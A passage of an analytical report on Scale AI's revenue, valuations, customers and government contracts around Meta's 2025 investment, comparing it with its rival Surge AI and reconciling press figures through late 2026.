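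The planned $150 million sale covered 0.6% of the company, and a high price could benefit buyers who already owned shares. A fund with 5% of Scale AI could report a paper gain of $560 million if the valuation rose from $13.8 billion to $25 billion, far more than it would spend in the sale. On the other hand, existing investors had seen the disappointing 2024 results and still wanted more shares. They were also probably buying common shares without a liquidation preference, which meant taking more risk per dollar than the 2024 investors had.

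Dolan and Nieva (2025), in *This AI Founder Has Unseated Taylor Swift*, used the $25 billion valuation from the small share sale to name Lucy Guo the world's youngest self-made woman billionaire. They estimated her stake at just under 5%, worth nearly $1.2 billion. At the 2024 valuation, it would have been worth about $660 million.

It is doubtful that the sale ever closed. Dolan and Nieva reported in mid-April that Scale AI planned to complete it by June 1, and one of their sources said it would "go ahead provided the sky doesn't fall down". Braun (2025), writing in Fortune the next day, still gave the company's current valuation as $14 billion. On June 8, a week after the planned completion date, a Bloomberg story in Fortune (2025) revealed that Meta was in talks to invest. It also put Scale AI's last valuation by investors at about $14 billion, in 2024, and mentioned the tender offer only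 as something that had been under discussion.

Later accounts also leave out the $25 billion valuation. Contrary Research's list of valuations goes from the 2024 round directly to Meta's purchase, and Forbes wrote in 2026 that Scale AI was worth $13.8 billion before the Meta deal, although it had used the higher figure to estimate Guo's fortune. The sale probably never closed. Holders who learned that Meta might buy at a valuation above $25 billion had good reason to wait. The $25 billion is therefore best treated as a valuation at which some investors were ready to buy a small number of shares, rather than as a completed round.

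### A larger rival

Soon after the Meta deal, The Information reported that a little-known competitor, Surge AI, was bigger than Scale AI. Edwin Chen, a former engineer at Google, Facebook and Twitter, had founded Surge in 2020 with his own savings and never taken outside investment. The people negotiating Scale's share sale may have thought they were buying into the market leader. Newcomer still called Scale "the juggernaut of the sector" in June 2025.

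Vinn and Hu (2025) reported for Reuters that Surge was profitable and took in more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with Scale AI's $870 million. The Surge figure seems to come from the company itself, which shared it with staff, according to *A look at Scale AI rival Surge AI*, Ben's Bites' summary of The Information's profile. Contrary Research's profile of Surge gives a more precise figure of $1.2 billion. No outsider is known to have audited either company, but even at $1 billion, Surge's revenue would be 15% higher than Scale AI's.

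Surge had higher revenue than Scale AI but may have sold fewer hours of work. TBPN Digest says it charged two to five times Scale AI's rates, which would mean it did between about a quarter and three-fifths as much work for its $1 billion. Its success is evidence that AI developers would pay a great deal for better data, which supports Scale AI's move towards specialists and weakens the argument that labelling is a commodity in which the cheapest supplier wins.

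Surge competed with Scale AI for the same budgets. Contrary Research reports that Meta, a customer and shareholder of Scale AI, spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, equal to almost a third of Scale AI's revenue for the second half of the year. This competition may help explain why Scale AI's growth slowed, although none of the reports on the missed targets gives a cause.

Scale AI's $25 billion valuation also looks expensive compared with Surge's asking price. In July 2025 Surge was seeking a valuation of more than $15 billion, or about 15 times its 2024 revenue, while the buyers in Scale AI's tender offer were prepared to pay 29 times. Surge's talks were still at an early stage. By September, Forbes estimated its value at $24 billion, or 20 times revenue of $1.2 billion, and investors were discussing $30 billion. No Surge round had closed by August 2026.

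## Who the customers were, and what 2025 brought

### The AI developers

Google was Scale AI's largest customer. It paid about $150 million in 2024, or 17% of Scale AI's revenue, and planned to pay about $200 million in 2025, according to Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters article that relied on unnamed sources. The planned amount was 10% of the $2 billion in revenue that Scale AI projected for 2025, which was more than double its 2024 revenue. To reach $2 billion, the company needed its other customers to raise their combined spending by 150%, from about $720 million to $1.8 billion.

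Meta was also among the largest customers, but its spending before the deal is not public. If Google was the largest, Meta paid no more than about $150 million in 2024.

OpenAI spent far less than Google and was already leaving. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, gives no figure but reports that Scale AI met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs. An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company had decided over the previous six to 12 months that it needed more expertise than Scale AI could provide. By then OpenAI was building models that reason through problems and carry out tasks, and had turned to newer suppliers such as Mercor.

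Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI were also customers, but how much they spent is unknown. Generative AI made up about 90% of Scale AI's business in May 2024. If that share held all year, generative AI revenue was roughly $780 million, including $150 million from Google. No other customer paid more than Google, so the remaining $630 million came from at least five others. Scale AI could have survived losing any one customer, but it was at risk if several left for the same reason.

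### Government contracts

Scale AI has supplied the Pentagon with language models since 2020, according to Forbes, and in 2025 it began leading Thunderforge, a project to use AI agents in military planning. It also labels data for the US government.

The contracts whose values Scale AI's executives cite most often are too recent to explain its revenue before the Meta deal. CNBC (2025) dates a $99 million Defense Department contract to August 2025 and another for $100 million to September. Komo, a site that compiles company information, also lists a $249 million Defense Department agreement, but the site is unreliable on Scale AI's finances.

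Such values are often ceilings, the most that agencies may order. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) specifies this for the $100 million contract. Agencies commit money order by order, and Scale AI earns revenue only as it delivers the work. If agencies used up a $100 million ceiling evenly over five years, Scale AI would take in $20 million a year, about 2% of its 2024 revenue. They might also order much less, or reach the ceiling early. In May 2026 the Pentagon's AI office raised a Scale AI ceiling fivefold to $500 million, according to the job site Simplify.

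Contract ceilings therefore can't be used to estimate the government's share of revenue, and the company's other figures don't help much. The 10% of business outside generative AI included self-driving work, and some government customers bought language-model software such as Donovan, which may be counted in the other 90%.

Reuters' sources expected government customers to stay after the Meta deal, but at least one large piece of Scale AI's government work later went to a start-up called Enabled Intelligence. In July 2026, a court upheld the award of the $708 million spy-agency contract.

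### Why buyers could leave quickly

A labelling company learns much about what its customers are building. Customers often give Scale AI proprietary data and prototype products, and the tasks themselves also reveal their plans. If a developer pays doctors to correct a model's diagnoses, Scale AI can tell that the developer is working on medicine and see where the model still fails. Developers could accept this while Scale AI was independent, but once Meta was about to own nearly half of the company, Meta's rivals feared that Meta would learn their research priorities and plans.

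Customers could also leave easily. Large customers commit for only a year and self-serve customers make no commitment, according to Sacra. A customer that changes supplier doesn't have to rebuild its software. It needs another company with suitable workers, and by 2025 there were several. Google had been spreading its work among more suppliers for over a year when it spoke to several of Scale AI's rivals in the week of the Meta deal. Two of Reuters' sources said the structure of labelling contracts would let Google move quickly.

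### Meta's purchase

Scale AI announced the deal on June 12, 2025. Meta invested $14.3 billion at a valuation of more than $29 billion and reportedly received 49% of the company in non-voting shares, according to Fortune (2025). Wang went to work on AI at Meta but stayed on Scale AI's board, and about ten employees moved with him. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

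Most of Meta's money went to Scale AI's shareholders. In its quarterly report, Meta (2025) describes buying a minority of the company's "outstanding equity". Five months later, Scale AI had $1 billion on its balance sheet, about what it reportedly had before the deal.

Meta recorded $13.79 billion of the price as an investment in shares. The news site Semafor reported that the investment was partly an advance payment for data, which could account for the remaining $500 million or so, as could the cost of hiring Wang and the others. If only the $13.79 billion paid for Meta's 49% stake, the implied valuation of Scale is $28.1 billion.

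Meta also reportedly promised to spend at least $450 million a year with Scale AI for five years, three times what Google paid in 2024. Simplify cites a Forbes estimate that this yearly amount, promised through 2030, equals nearly half of Scale AI's sales. It was more than twice what Google had planned to spend in 2025, but it left Scale AI far more dependent on Meta than it had been on Google.

| Customer | Spending before the deal | Response to the deal |
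|---|---|---|
| Google | about $150 million in 2024, $200 million planned for 2025 | planned to leave, according to unnamed sources |
| Meta | unknown, no more than Google's | reportedly promised at least $450 million a year |
| OpenAI | unknown, far less than Google's | confirmed that it was phasing out its work |
| Microsoft | unknown | backed away, according to unnamed sources |
| xAI | unknown | paused its work, according to press reports |

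Right after the Meta deal was announced, OpenAI's finance chief said the company meant to keep working with Scale AI. Days later, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company was phasing out that work.

Droege tried to reassure Scale AI's other customers by saying that Meta would get no preferential access (Mathew 2025, *Scale AI CEO stresses startup's independence after Meta deal*). In November 2025 the finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, told CNBC that Scale AI still worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies". At the time, its website listed Meta as a customer but not Google, OpenAI or xAI. Some of their work with Scale AI may have continued or resumed. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal 2026) still names OpenAI and Google among the developers that Scale AI's frontier data team serves, but the article retells another outlet's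 report and gives no amounts.

### What Scale AI took in

Scale AI told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion. That was less than 15% above the 2024 figure and about half of the projected $2 billion.

Executives had described the year much more favorably. In September 2025 Droege told Axios that the company had grown "every single month since the deal happened". Scale AI's annual review (2026) called 2025 its "biggest year of revenue ever" and said that the data business was now profitable. These claims are compatible with the figure the company gave Forbes, but the revenue claims were easy to meet. Revenue was about $470 million in the second half of 2024, so staying at that level throughout 2025 would have produced a record $940 million. And if sales fell when customers left in June, the monthly growth since then may only have been a recovery from that drop.

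*Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2025. That is $83 million a month, only about 6% above the monthly average for the second half of 2024. It is also a third below the $1.5 billion that Bloomberg's source gave for the end of 2024, which is further reason to doubt the source's figure.

Scale AI also reported "strong year-over-year growth" in its data business and said that revenue from its applications business, which builds AI systems for companies and governments, more than doubled in the second half. But total revenue grew by less than 15%, so if applications revenue grew faster than that over the year, data revenue grew by less than 15%.

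The value of Scale AI's new contracts seems to have fallen in 2025. The company reported over $1 billion in new business for the year, compared with more than $1.5 billion for 2024, a drop of about a third if it counted both years the same way. The 2025 figure can't include all of Meta's reported five-year commitment, which would total $2.25 billion.

In August 2025 a spokesperson told CNBC that Scale AI had generated close to $1 billion in 2024, which would mean that revenue hardly grew in 2025. But the investor documents and the company's later statement to Forbes both put 2024 revenue at $870 million, so the spokesperson was probably rounding up.

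Like Latka, Komo presents the 2025 revenue projection as the actual result. It writes that revenue "roughly doubled to ~$2 billion" and takes this as proof that Scale AI's new business more than made up for the customers it lost, but Scale AI never received that much revenue.

### Why revenue fell short

The Meta deal appears to have driven customers away. Google had planned to spend $200 million with Scale AI in 2025, and about half of that was still to come when the deal was announced. The chief executive of Handshake, a rival, told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight". The chief executive of Labelbox, another rival, expected his company to gain hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue by the end of the year from customers leaving Scale AI. Both men were promoting their own companies, but Scale AI was clearly under strain. In July it laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff,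 and stopped working with 500 contractors. Droege cited "shifts in market demand" as one reason, according to the news site OODA Loop.

However, the departures are too small to explain the whole gap. Scale AI missed the projection by $1 billion. If Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had each planned to spend as much as Google, which is a generous assumption, and all four had stopped paying at the end of June, Scale AI would have lost $400 million in revenue.

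The $2 billion projection also seems to have been out of reach before the deal. To meet it by growing steadily from the late-2024 average of $78 million a month, Scale AI would have needed about $750 million in revenue by the end of June. The company says both of its businesses did better in the second half of 2025 than in the first. If so, first-half revenue was less than $500 million, since the total for the year was just under $1 billion.

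Droege's figures allow a closer estimate of revenue in the first half of 2025. He told Axios in September that applications were bringing in $200 million to $300 million. If the year's total was $250 million and the second half brought in twice as much as the first, applications earned about $83 million by June. The data business would then have taken in about $740 million over the year, with at most half of it, or $370 million, before July. Scale AI's revenue for the first half was therefore at most about $450 million, slightly less than in the previous six months. On these figures, growth had stopped by early 2025, so the deal, announced in mid-June, came too late to have caused the change.

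The estimate relies on statements executives made while trying to show that the deal had done no harm. If they exaggerated revenue in the second half, the first half was stronger than estimated and the deal did more damage. But the projection would be plausible only if they were very wrong. If Scale AI had brought in $750 million in revenue by June, it would have brought in less than $250 million in the rest of the year, a drop of two-thirds when it claimed to be growing steadily.

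Meta's purchases may hide part of the fall in revenue from other customers. If Meta's promised spending began immediately, it paid about $225 million in the second half. Second-half revenue was about $540 million on the estimate above, which leaves about $315 million from other customers. Those customers probably paid more than $350 million in the first half, assuming Meta was still spending no faster than Google had in 2024. If the promised spending began only in 2026, other customers paid more than $315 million in the second half.

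The deal probably did cost Scale AI sales, then, but most of the shortfall came from a projection that was already too high.

### The valuation in late 2026

Scale AI's latest confirmed valuation was still $29 billion at the start of December 2026, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a Chinese news item about its new finance chief. That is about 29 times 2025 revenue. Buyers in the spring 2025 share sale were prepared to pay the same multiple of past revenue.

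The $29 billion valuation is hard to interpret as the value of the business alone, because Meta also hired Wang. Fortune called the deal "the world's most expensive acqui-hire", meaning a purchase made mainly to recruit people. Cinelli rejects that description and told CNBC that the question of justifying the valuation would "solve itself". Meta's accounts from June 2025 don't provide an independent valuation, because Meta carries the stake at cost and adjusts it only if the shares lose value or similar ones sell at a different price.

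Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) reports that Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, became chief executive in August 2026 and that the company expects applications to overtake data within 18 months. Scale AI expected applications revenue to roughly double in 2026, and Faisal puts its total revenue target at more than $1 billion. If applications reach $500 million and the total only just passes $1 billion, data revenue will fall from about $740 million to little more than $500 million. In early December, Scale AI cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team.
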